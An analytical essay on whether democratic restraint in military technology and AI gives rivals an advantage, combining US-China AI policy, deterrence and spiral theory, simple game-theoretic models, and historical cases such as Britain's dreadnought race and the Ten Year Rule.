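# Does Democratic Restraint in Military Technology and AI Give Rivals an Advantage?

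## What does it mean for a democracy to hold back from a technology competition?

Rival states compete in military technology when each tries to develop, buy and field better weapons and supporting systems than the other. A state shows restraint when it chooses not to develop, deploy or use a capability it could have. It may cancel a program, leave a finished weapon in storage, or sign a treaty against a weapon. People have long disagreed about whether the rival will then exploit the gap, ignore it, or hold back too.

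Today the dispute is mostly about competition in artificial intelligence (AI) between the United States and China. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) identifies 2017 as the turning point. That year, the Pentagon set up Project Maven to speed up its use of machine learning, and China published a national AI plan that covered security as well as the economy.

In a democracy, many people can bring about restraint. Legislatures can refuse money, voters can object, and private companies can turn down contracts. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, sees fewer such constraints in China. In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), she wrote that Beijing can give AI whatever resources it likes and draw on civilian companies at will, and that it may not accept the ethical limits that the United States and its allies do.

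### The two claims

One claim is that democratic restraint gives rivals an opening, meaning a usable advantage they gain because the other side held back. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon as Secretary of War, has given the bluntest official version. In his January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), he tells commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend.

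This idea predates Hegseth's memo. In 2023 the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, said "No" to calls for a six-month pause in AI development, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). Two US Army captains, Maggie Smith and Teddy MacDonald, explained the reasoning in a Modern War Institute article, arguing that "short-term risk aversion is really long-term risk seeking". They meant that a military that avoids accidents now may face a better-armed enemy later.

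The newsletter ChinaTalk is among those who disagree. Its December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, concludes that the United States could slow down and probably still stay ahead, and that slowing down is "more compatible" with keeping the lead than is commonly assumed. Part of the reason is that Chinese labs learn from American models, so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed.

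The other claim is that only a technological leader can shape the norms for military AI. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, which may or may not have the force of law. Flournoy comes close to this claim. She warns that slow adoption could cost Washington the military superiority that "underwrites" American interests and "the rules-based international order". That is a statement about order in general, and rules for AI would be one instance of it. (She also discloses advisory roles, one past and one current, at two companies that sell AI to the military.)

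In *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, Kritski and Almeida (2026) give a different account of where norms come from, citing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons as proof that "scientific concern and international cooperation can establish global norms against high-risk technologies". Their example weakens the word "only" more than the claim as a whole, since the United States and the Soviet Union both backed that treaty.

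Either claim can be true without the other. A state might give up a weapon without becoming militarily weaker and still lose influence over the rules. It might also fall behind militarily but continue to write the rules.

### Six ways of holding back

Budget cuts are the easiest act of restraint to misread. They are a form of retrenchment, a deliberate reduction in a state's spending or commitments abroad and in defense. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones, up from $225.9 million in the current year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The bill summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* includes an additional $3 billion for the group. That is about a twentieth of the request but more than ten times the current budget, so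 whether it counts as holding back depends on which of the two it is compared with.

A democracy that chooses not to develop a technology has neither the knowledge nor the weapon. If it develops the technology but holds off on deploying it, perhaps for more testing, it still has the knowledge. ChinaTalk makes this distinction for AI models, saying that a cap on computing power slows the growth of capability but a longer wait before public release does not.

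Not using a capability is an even narrower form of restraint. After a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Both countries keep their systems and go on improving them. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

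Refusing to sell technology to a rival is a way of competing rather than holding back, because the seller gives up revenue to slow the rival down. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under license but nothing more advanced, and in November it also tightened the rules on renting chips in overseas data centers.

A state can also stay out of the forums where others make rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, scores of countries signed a declaration on open and trustworthy AI. China signed and the United States did not, Fortune (2025) reported. Staying out gives up no capability, so it matters for the claim about norms but hardly for the claim about openings. The Paris declaration covered AI in general, but governments faced a similar choice about their armed forces at the 2026 summit on military AI.

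### Who holds back, and on what terms

Under unilateral restraint, a democracy holds back without asking for anything in return. Conditional restraint lasts only while the rival does some stated thing, such as keeping its own system out of service. Agreed restraint is part of a bargain with the rival. The Trump–Xi understanding on human control of military AI is a thin bargain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

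A company can hold back without its government doing so. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in late 2026 that they had slowed internal development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said this had hurt its competitive position. Senior Chinese AI figures declined to follow. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount," as quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

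A company can prohibit military uses of its technology that the government wants to allow. Hegseth's memo of January 9 gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On July 8, the day of that deadline, OpenAI published principles under which its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon can buy the same capability from another supplier without that limit, the United States has not held back.

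### Deterrence, the security dilemma and arms control

Deterrence is preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would likely fail or bring too much harm in return. Deterrence by denial lowers the attacker's expectation of success. Flournoy gives the example of large numbers of cheap unmanned craft, which could greatly complicate a Chinese operation against Taiwan, where China would have the advantage of fighting close to home. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation even if the attack succeeds. A state that gives up the cheap craft loses some of its ability to deter by denial but may still be able to threaten the same retaliation, so the effect of restraint on deterrence depends on what the state gives up.

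A security dilemma arises when steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even if none of them wants war. *US should not view AI devt through lens of ‘hegemonic preservation’*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the dilemma from China's side. In its account, American restrictions push China to build up its own technology, and Washington may then see the build-up as a new threat and restrict more. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is standard in the theory. Scholars disagree about whether the greater danger is that weakness invites aggression, as in the deterrence model, or that arming provokes fear and counter-arming, as in the spiral model.

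Arms control covers limits on weapons or their use that rivals adopt to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. The AI incident notification mechanism that the United States and China announced after a September 2026 summit is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. It is not arms control because it doesn't limit either side's forces.

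Military AI is any AI that armed forces use. Mishra and colleagues include a US logistics planning tool from the late 1980s, the software that Ukraine used to merge satellite images with classified intelligence, and Israel's Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. Someone who wants restraint in the use of AI for targeting may not object to software that predicts when an engine needs repair.

### Is the competition an arms race?

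Hegseth's memo uses the phrase "the AI arms race". Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that this label is wrong. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons.

Scharre's main test came from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states at once, caused by pressure from their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms-race growth above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 25. American spending on military AI fell far short of this standard, with one estimate for 2020 putting it at $5 billion, or 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

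Scharre called the competition a security dilemma with two dangers. Automation could speed up combat until humans lose control of it, and the hurry to field systems could lead militaries to skimp on testing. He cited the V-22 Osprey aircraft as a precedent for the second danger. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic effect, and that effect later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. He recommended continuing to compete, testing thoroughly, and no longer talking about an arms race, because such talk encourages other states to cut corners.

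The 2027 defense request was 42 percent larger than the previous year's budget. The part that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a fast-track budget procedure, included $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Together, these are about 7 percent of the whole request, ten times the share that Scharre had cited.

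The comparison is rough, though. Task & Purpose reported that the drone figure is the first to combine all of the Pentagon's unmanned efforts, so the jump overstates the growth. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $13.5 billion of the total for logistics and only $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy".

The money has not arrived either. The Senate committee's bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about 0.6 percent of its total. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on December 5, 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not work, though he still expected to reach the full sum by other means. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the bill the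 largest annual discretionary defense total in American history after inflation, but puts it at 3.22 percent of national output, well below the Cold War average.

The American spending request looks like an arms race by Wallace's measure, but the money appropriated so far does not. Even if Congress funded the full request, that would meet only half of the definition, which also requires China's spending to surge at the same time and for the same reason.

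Deployment has moved faster than budgets. The Department of War strategy gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models and sets a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. It also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate. This is very close to the behavior Scharre warned about, whatever the competition is called.

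### Four tests of an opening

Four things determine whether a gap between two arsenals gives a rival an opening: whether the rival wants to exploit the gap, whether the technology is worth having, whether the restrained side can recover in time, and whether it would have done better by competing.

In an invented case, a democracy called Arden faces its rival, Brask, across a strait. Arden's parliament stops work on robot boats that hunt submarines, while Brask keeps building them.

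The first thing to consider is Brask's motive. If it wants to close the strait, it can use the boats to do so. If it mainly fears an attack on its own ports, it may build them and never use the advantage they give. Motives are hard to judge from outside, and fear alone can keep both sides building. Kritski and Almeida observe, for example, that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would help the other.

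The boats also may not work. If cheap decoys fool them, Brask has wasted its money and Arden has saved money by holding back. Scharre gives poison gas in the First World War as an example of a weapon that added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

Suppose the boats do work, and Brask needs 36 months to build enough of them to matter. Arden could restart its program and catch up in 18. If Arden notices at once, it catches up with 18 months to spare. But there is usually a detection lag, the time between a rival's breakthrough and the other side's discovery of it. With a lag of 24 months, Arden catches up in month 42, and Brask has a six-month opening.

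Even then, Arden may have chosen well. If it had kept building, Brask might have doubled its own order out of fear. The balance would then have stayed the same, but both countries would have spent more, and both navies would have had half-tested boats in the same narrow strait. Or Brask might have seen that it could not win and given up, which would make parliament's decision a serious mistake. We can't observe what would have happened if Arden had kept building, so any answer has to come from theory and comparison with other cases.

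## What do theories of deterrence and arms races predict when one side holds back?

Theorists of arms races give two opposite answers because they assume different things about the rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared these two views, the deterrence model and the spiral model, in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

In the deterrence model, the rival is determined to expand, shares few interests with the democracy, and knows that the democracy does not plan to attack. It takes any concession as a sign of weak resolve. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, also lists the assumption that a state that shows weakness on one issue loses credibility on others. So when Arden, the invented democracy, stops work on its submarine-hunting boats, its rival Brask keeps building its own and probably presses Arden on fishing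 rights as well. Under this model, Arden should match Brask's program and concede nothing.

In the spiral model, the rival arms out of fear. Brask builds boats because it fears for its ports, Arden sees the boats as a threat and builds more of its own, and Brask's fear grows. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) traces this model to the security dilemma. Concessions carry little risk in this model because backing down on one issue hardly affects a state's credibility on another. The recommended policy is to reassure Brask, since if Arden holds back, Brask should slow down too, or at least lose a reason to speed up.

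### Why the same build-up fits both models

Suppose Brask doubles its order for boats a year after Arden's parliament votes to stop. Someone who believes the deterrence model will conclude that Brask is exploiting the gap, while someone who believes the spiral model will conclude that Brask doesn't trust the vote to last.

Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, pointed out that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce the same hostile acts, so behavior alone doesn't show which one is driving a state. If it did, governments would presumably notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. He thought historians needed the archives to identify the motive, and he didn't expect even the archives to be conclusive.

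The Cuban missile crisis shows why, because Khrushchev's motives can be read as defensive or offensive. Moscow's worries about Cuba and about its own weakness in missiles make the crisis look like a security dilemma. Later research suggested that Khrushchev also wanted the missiles to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which seems offensive. But Jervis thinks his aims in Berlin were themselves defensive, mainly to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany.

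Governments can overestimate or underestimate a rival's hostility. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that a country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) uses the remark to show how a state sure of its own innocence will treat any objection as proof of aggression. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

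Anyone judging China's AI program today can observe China's behavior but cannot read the government records that might explain it, so a Chinese build-up after an American pause would not by itself show which model was right.

### Rivals that are both greedy and afraid

Glaser distinguished greed from insecurity, which the original models had conflated. A greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than security, and an insecure state fears attack. The deterrence model describes a greedy state that feels secure, and the spiral model describes an insecure state that isn't greedy. Glaser argued that neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure.

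Both kinds of advice are risky with such a rival, because arming against it adds to its fear and conceding to it may encourage its ambition. One option is to give up only some weapons. Glaser notes that a purely defensive strategy has most of the features of a cooperative policy even when a state adopts it alone. Arden might give up the boats that threaten Brask's submarines but keep the mines and shore missiles that would stop a landing. Brask would then have less to fear, and would gain little even if it were ambitious.

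Glaser focused on political effects but accepted that the military benefits of competing can sometimes outweigh them. In extreme cases, a rival may misjudge the other side so badly that war is unavoidable, and preparing to fight then takes priority.

Restraint also can't reassure some rivals that aren't greedy. In what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own ideas of what safety requires make that bargain impossible. He gives the example of two states that each feel secure only with the larger army. Washington and Beijing have the same problem if each feels safe only when it is ahead in AI.

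### Four worlds, and where AI might fall

The danger of holding back also depends on the weapons. Jervis asked whether offense or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. He also asked whether anyone can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. Combining the answers gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
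|---|---|---|
| Postures look the same | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close. | A security dilemma, but a mild one. Both sides can be fairly safe at once. Most of history looks like this. |
| Postures look different | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons. |

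On the right-hand side of the table, restraint carries little risk. Jervis argued that if defense is strong enough, a state can live with forces much smaller than its rival's. In the top left, even a small gap is dangerous, and a peaceful state cannot prove that it is peaceful. In the bottom row, a state can hold back and wait, because a rival that wants to attack must first build weapons that reveal its intent.

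Jervis's article doesn't discuss AI, so placing it in the table means extending his tests. Most military AI seems to belong in the top row. Ukraine's software for merging intelligence would be just as useful to an invader. It is hard to tell from outside a data center whether the models inside are being used to plan an attack or schedule engine repairs. A military can also change what its software does faster than it can build a fleet, so a rival gets less warning.

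Some AI-guided hardware is easier to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis counted a weapon as purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Short-range drones that guard a coast nearly fit that definition. But he warned that weapons with limited range can also support an attack, since Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel depended on air defenses that covered the battlefield. He also held that weapons relying on surprise are almost always offensive, which would include a secret way into an enemy's computer network.

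It is harder to say whether AI favors offense or defense. Even with the 1973 war to study, Jervis couldn't decide in 1978 whether tanks or anti-tank missiles had the advantage. Leaders often act on a wrong guess. In 1914 they expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if they had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Military leaders who believe that the faster side in AI will win may behave as if they were in the most dangerous world, whether or not they are.

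Missile submarines let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack, and Jervis thought they were too inaccurate to be much use for striking first at military targets. Hunting them threatens that ability to retaliate, so he suggested that a peaceful state could show its intentions by giving up anti-submarine research and weapons. If Brask has missile submarines, Arden's decision to stop work on its boats is the kind of restraint most likely to reassure Brask. But Jervis noted that a state may need the research to learn how to protect its own submarines, and that the same equipment protects merchant ships in a long war.

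### A single bet on the rival

Jervis used Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to show how states that want the same thing can fail to get it. Hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will cooperate only if he expects the others to do the same.

Suppose the payoffs to a democracy are these:

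| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Democracy arms | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival also holds back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better only if 4p > 2 + p, that is, if p > 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back should still arm, even though it most wants mutual restraint.

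If defense is easy enough that holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0, restraint is worth 1 + 3p and the threshold falls to 1/2. With these numbers, any other one-point change in restraint's favor would have the same effect. Holding back alone could stay at 0 while mutual restraint rose to 5, arming alone fell to 2, or mutual arming fell to 1. Jervis put special weight on the harm from being exploited because he thought fear was the main driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does.

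The dispute over the hydrogen bomb was about this payoff. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe.

Planners can also leave the best outcome out of their calculation. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about whether to build a railway toward the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo covers the cases where only Britain builds, only Russia builds, and both build, and concludes that Britain should build. It omits the case where neither country builds.

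The stag hunt applies to a rival that prefers mutual restraint to arming alone. If Brask would instead get 5 from arming alone, it does better by arming no matter what Arden does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If two such states face this choice only once, neither has a reason to hold back.

The game becomes Chicken if mutual arming is the worst result for both sides, as it might be if a race could end in disaster. A state that expects its rival to arm should hold back, because being exploited is better than disaster. But the rival can take advantage of this by convincing the state that it will arm no matter what.

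### Cheating and the detection lag

Even greedy states can restrain themselves if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose two states agree to hold back, and each promises to arm permanently once it catches the other cheating. In each period, a state gets T if it cheats undetected, R if both hold back, and P if both arm, where T > R > P. Let d be the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one, and k the number of periods it takes to detect cheating.

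A state that keeps the bargain gets R in every period, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on, which adds up to [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Keeping the bargain is at least as good if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and d = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1/3. With a lag of four periods, dᵏ is about 0.41 and restraint holds, but with a lag of five it is about 0.328 and restraint fails. The total payoff from honesty is 20, compared with 18.9 from cheating with a four-period lag and 20.1 with a five-period lag.

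If a period is six months, the 24-month lag in the story of Arden and Brask is four periods. An agreement between them would survive that lag, but another six months of concealment would break it. If governments are more patient, with d raised to 0.9, restraint can survive a lag of ten periods. A smaller prize for cheating also helps. With T = 4.5 and d = 0.8, restraint survives a lag of seven periods.

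The formula leaves out how badly the victim suffers while the cheating goes on. This omission doesn't matter as long as the victim can still carry out its threat to arm. If a few periods of cheating would leave it unable to respond, the threat won't deter cheating, and the agreement fails even with a short lag.

Jervis recommended inspections, which shorten the delay before cheating is detected. He also recommended splitting one large bargain into many small ones, which reduces both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. How well inspections work depends on what is being inspected, and software is harder to count than missiles.

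### Small steps that invite an answer

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a way to begin reducing tensions when neither side trusts the other enough to sign an agreement. One side first takes a conciliatory step, which should be small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. It announces the step beforehand, as Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* explains. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger and riskier, and if it doesn't, the first side has lost little.

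In the stag hunt, suppose Arden tries a step one-tenth as large as full restraint, so that every gain and loss compared with mutual arming shrinks to a tenth. Mutual restraint is now worth 2.2, arming alone 2.1, mutual arming 2 and restraint alone 1.8. The threshold is still 2/3, so Arden needs to be just as confident that its rival will also hold back as it would for full restraint.

If Arden puts the chance that Brask will reciprocate at 50%, full restraint leaves Arden 0.5 worse off on average than arming, while a small step leaves it only 0.05 worse off. The small step also teaches Arden something about Brask. If Brask's response raises Arden's estimate to 80%, full restraint becomes better than arming by 0.4 on average. This is a good argument for small steps as experiments, provided that the rival's response is informative.

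A small act of restraint may not build trust. A greedy rival can match it to encourage a bigger concession, and a frightened one may see it as a trick. Jervis observed that states in a security dilemma tend to suspect that friendly moves are meant to make them lower their guard. A state therefore has to give up enough to be believed without putting itself in danger, and there may be no step that meets both conditions.

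### Why shifting power can cause war without any mistake

In the stag hunt, states arm because they fear what their rival will do. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that war can break out even when both states know everything about each other, because a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep its promises once it has more power.

Suppose a rising state now has a 40 percent chance of winning a war against a declining one. The winner would take all the disputed territory, but the fighting would destroy 20 percent of its value. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 48 percent of the original value. But suppose the rising state's chance of winning will soon reach 70 percent. It can then demand 56 percent of the territory without fighting, since it could expect that much from a war. The declining state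 would be left with 44 percent, so it does better by attacking now.

The rising state would be willing to promise to take less, because peace would leave more to share. But both sides know that once it was stronger, it would have reason to break the promise. If the rising state's chance of winning had risen only to 60 percent, the declining state could have expected to keep 52 percent, and there would have been no war.

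If both states care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is that the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of value that survives the fighting, exceeds the share destroyed. If war would destroy 20 percent, the shift must be larger than 25 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no shift could be large enough. A shift in power therefore cannot easily explain a very destructive war unless leaders underestimate the damage.

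This result makes the ability to catch up less reassuring for a democracy that holds back. If Brask knows that its lead will last only six months, it may decide to use that lead before it ends. The same problem arises in Powell's model of two states bargaining while power shifts, where the side that is weak today and strong tomorrow can't promise to be generous later. A rival has much more reason to attack when the gap is large and closes quickly than when it is small or closes slowly.

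Powell also found that the cost of deterrence can lead to war, which is an argument for restraint. A state may prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence every year, forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." In the simplest version of Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if the two sides' combined military spending takes a larger share of their resources than a war would destroy. If both sides agreed to cut spending, war would then become less likely, as long as the cuts didn't make a war easier to win.

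### How arming makes peace worth less

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) uses a model that includes the cost of weapons, in which two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A state that spends heavily on deterrence has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so peace is worth less to it and attacking is more tempting. Its rival then has to arm more to deter it, which makes peace worth less to the rival too. This feedback can occur even when neither state is mistaken about the other.

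Two states can partly escape an arms race by agreeing to arm less, but only down to a limit that Fearon calls the "war constraint". Below it, one of them would rather attack than live with the status quo. A democracy may therefore be able to cut its arms substantially without danger, then reach a point where one more cut invites an attack.

Weapons in Fearon's model also influence how states settle other disputes. A state that cuts back could stay safe and still get worse terms on trade or rules for new technology. This gives some support to the claim that military strength helps a state shape norms, although the model assumes that influence and doesn't test it.

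In a published correction, Fearon writes that when one state comes to value territory more, the other tends to hold more arms. So a democracy with no wish to expand may still need a large military if its rival wants more territory. He likens this to the political scientist David Lake's description of democracies as "powerful pacifists", which have strong armed forces but little interest in conquest.

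Trager (2024) extended Fearon's model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* and found that a greater advantage for offense can sometimes lead to better outcomes. This challenges Jervis's ranking of the four worlds. Even if AI favored the attacker, it would not necessarily make the world more dangerous.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a state as one person with one set of goals. In one of Powell's examples, two states would have stayed at peace if each had been a single decision-maker, but one chooses war because the faction in power is more likely to keep power if it fights and wins. Glaser similarly argues that a democracy's choices about restraint can strengthen either the moderates or the hard-liners in a rival's government, even if they don't change any leader's mind. A concession that succeeds one year could therefore fail in another.

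A second gap is misperception, since the bargain in the repeated game assumes that neither side ever wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If each period brings a 5 percent chance of such a false alarm, and a single one ends the bargain for good, the bargain has only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 periods. More forgiving rules would make the bargain last longer but would also make cheating safer.

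In *Three Types of Spirals*, an MIT course note, Van Evera distinguishes spirals caused by mistakes from those that aren't. Some leaders wrongly believe that threats will make others give in, and make bigger threats when the first ones fail. Others don't realize they are threatening anyone, as when American forces approached the Chinese border in Korea in 1950. Better information could stop both kinds of spiral. But a spiral can also begin when a state knows it is frightening its neighbor and sees no other way to be safe, and in that case explaining its intentions won't help.

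Finally, the worked games have only two players. Jervis wrote that states can hardly ever all feel secure unless each expects to have allies and face only a few enemies. In the original stag hunt, one hunter who runs off ruins the meal for the others. Suppose the same is true of restraint, the payoffs are unchanged, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all of them hold back is 73 percent with three rivals and 66 percent with four, just below the two-thirds that restraint needs.

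## When have rivals exploited a democracy's restraint?

Jervis wanted archival evidence of what rivals intended, and the archives for some past rivalries are now partly open. At least five times since 1906, a democracy held back from a weapon while a rival kept arming. In a sixth case, a democracy came close to holding back. In most of these cases the rival had begun arming before the democracy held back, so it is easy to blame restraint too much.

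### Britain's battleships, 1906–09

Before the First World War, navies measured their strength in capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers). HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. The outgoing British government had recommended starting four capital ships a year. The Liberals, who won the election of January 1906, preferred to spend the money on social programs. They ordered three ships, then three more, then two, as Sondhaus recounts in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*.

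| Budget year | Britain's 1905 plan | Britain's orders | Germany's orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Germany's 1908 naval law cut the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, according to Hansard (1911), the record of British parliamentary debates. Old ships came up for replacement sooner, so orders rose from three large ships a year to four, and stayed there until 1911. Steinberg (1971) quotes the full law in *The Novelle of 1908*.

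Germany published the bill in November 1907, a month before the Admiralty proposed the cut to two ships, so the bill was probably not a response to that proposal. The earlier British cuts may have mattered more. Sondhaus argues that British complacency after a German naval law of 1906 enabled Alfred von Tirpitz, the German naval secretary, to ask for more. But Tirpitz had been enlarging the fleet in stages since 1898, hoping to make Britain accept Germany as a world power, and in the summer of 1908 the Kaiser refused to slow the buildup.

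The British cuts weren't much of a signal to Berlin. Until well after 1906, worries about France, Russia and money shaped British shipbuilding more than Germany did, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*. The Admiralty also thought the cut to two was safe because Britain already had nine of the new ships built or under construction, while Germany had four.

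Britain's fast shipyards were a further safeguard, because Britain could let a rival start first and still finish more ships. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how confidence in this advantage faded between 1905 and 1908. British naval attachés toured the German yards and reported that the yards could now build about as fast as Britain's. Guns and turrets took longer to make than hulls, and Krupp, which made most of Germany's heavy guns, was enlarging its works by about five acres a year.

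Then reports arrived that Germany was secretly ordering ships ahead of schedule. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts, the new capital ships, by the spring of 1912. It now feared Germany would have 17, or even 21, against Britain's 18. After months of argument, the cabinet agreed to eight new ships, four of them conditional at first. Britain had started all eight by May 1910, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and most of them carried heavier guns than Germany's newest ships.

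The feared acceleration hardly happened. Germany started one ship a month early and had nine dreadnoughts in service in the spring of 1912. David Lloyd George, who had opposed the larger program, dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have suspected the Admiralty of inventing the scare to get its ships. Seligmann disagrees, having found that the Admiralty did receive such intelligence.

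Over the four years, Britain ordered as many ships as its 1905 plan called for. Holding back delayed four of them by one to three years and led to a political crisis, but it never gave Germany a lead it could use. Britain's restraint didn't slow German building either. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow drafted a plan to slow down in December 1908, a week after Britain told the German ambassador that it meant to build six ships and might build fewer if Germany cut back, but Tirpitz rejected the plan. Bülow had wanted a way out of the race for months, so the British threat may not have prompted his plan, but the timing favors the view that Britain should have kept building all along.

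### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the cabinet to let the ten-year period restart automatically every day. Military spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932, though much of the early drop came from demobilization.

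For most of this period Germany could not have exploited the gap, because the Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having an air force. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria. The restraint had therefore officially ended ten months before Hitler, the most dangerous rival, took office.

The armed forces received little new money after the rule ended, however, because the Treasury regarded the Depression as a greater danger than any foreign power. Early in 1934 a committee of officials named Germany as the main long-term threat and proposed a five-year program to repair the forces. Ministers halved the army's share. Large-scale rearmament began only in 1936, the year German troops marched into the Rhineland.

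Germany gained a great deal from the delay. In 1938 the British chiefs of staff advised that nothing Britain and France could do would stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, which strengthened the case for giving way at Munich. Britain also gave way because few people there wanted another war, however well armed the country was. In 1940 British factories built about 15,000 aircraft, while German factories built about 10,800. With radar, the new British fighters were enough to defend the island, but they came too late to help Czechoslovakia or Poland.

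The historian John Ferris argued in 1987 that the rule had little effect on the services' budgets in its first five years, which makes it a poor explanation for everything that went wrong. Defenders of the cuts add that weapons bought in the 1920s would have been obsolete by 1939. That is true of aircraft, but much less true of factories and skilled workers. Britain's capacity to make armor plate had shrunk so much that the Admiralty ordered some from Czechoslovakia.

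Most of the fault therefore seems to lie in the four years after the rule ended, when Britain had a known rival and still rearmed slowly. But the delay did more harm because of the rule. If Britain had bought few weapons in the 1920s but paid to keep its arms industry alive, it would still have saved most of the money and could have rearmed faster.

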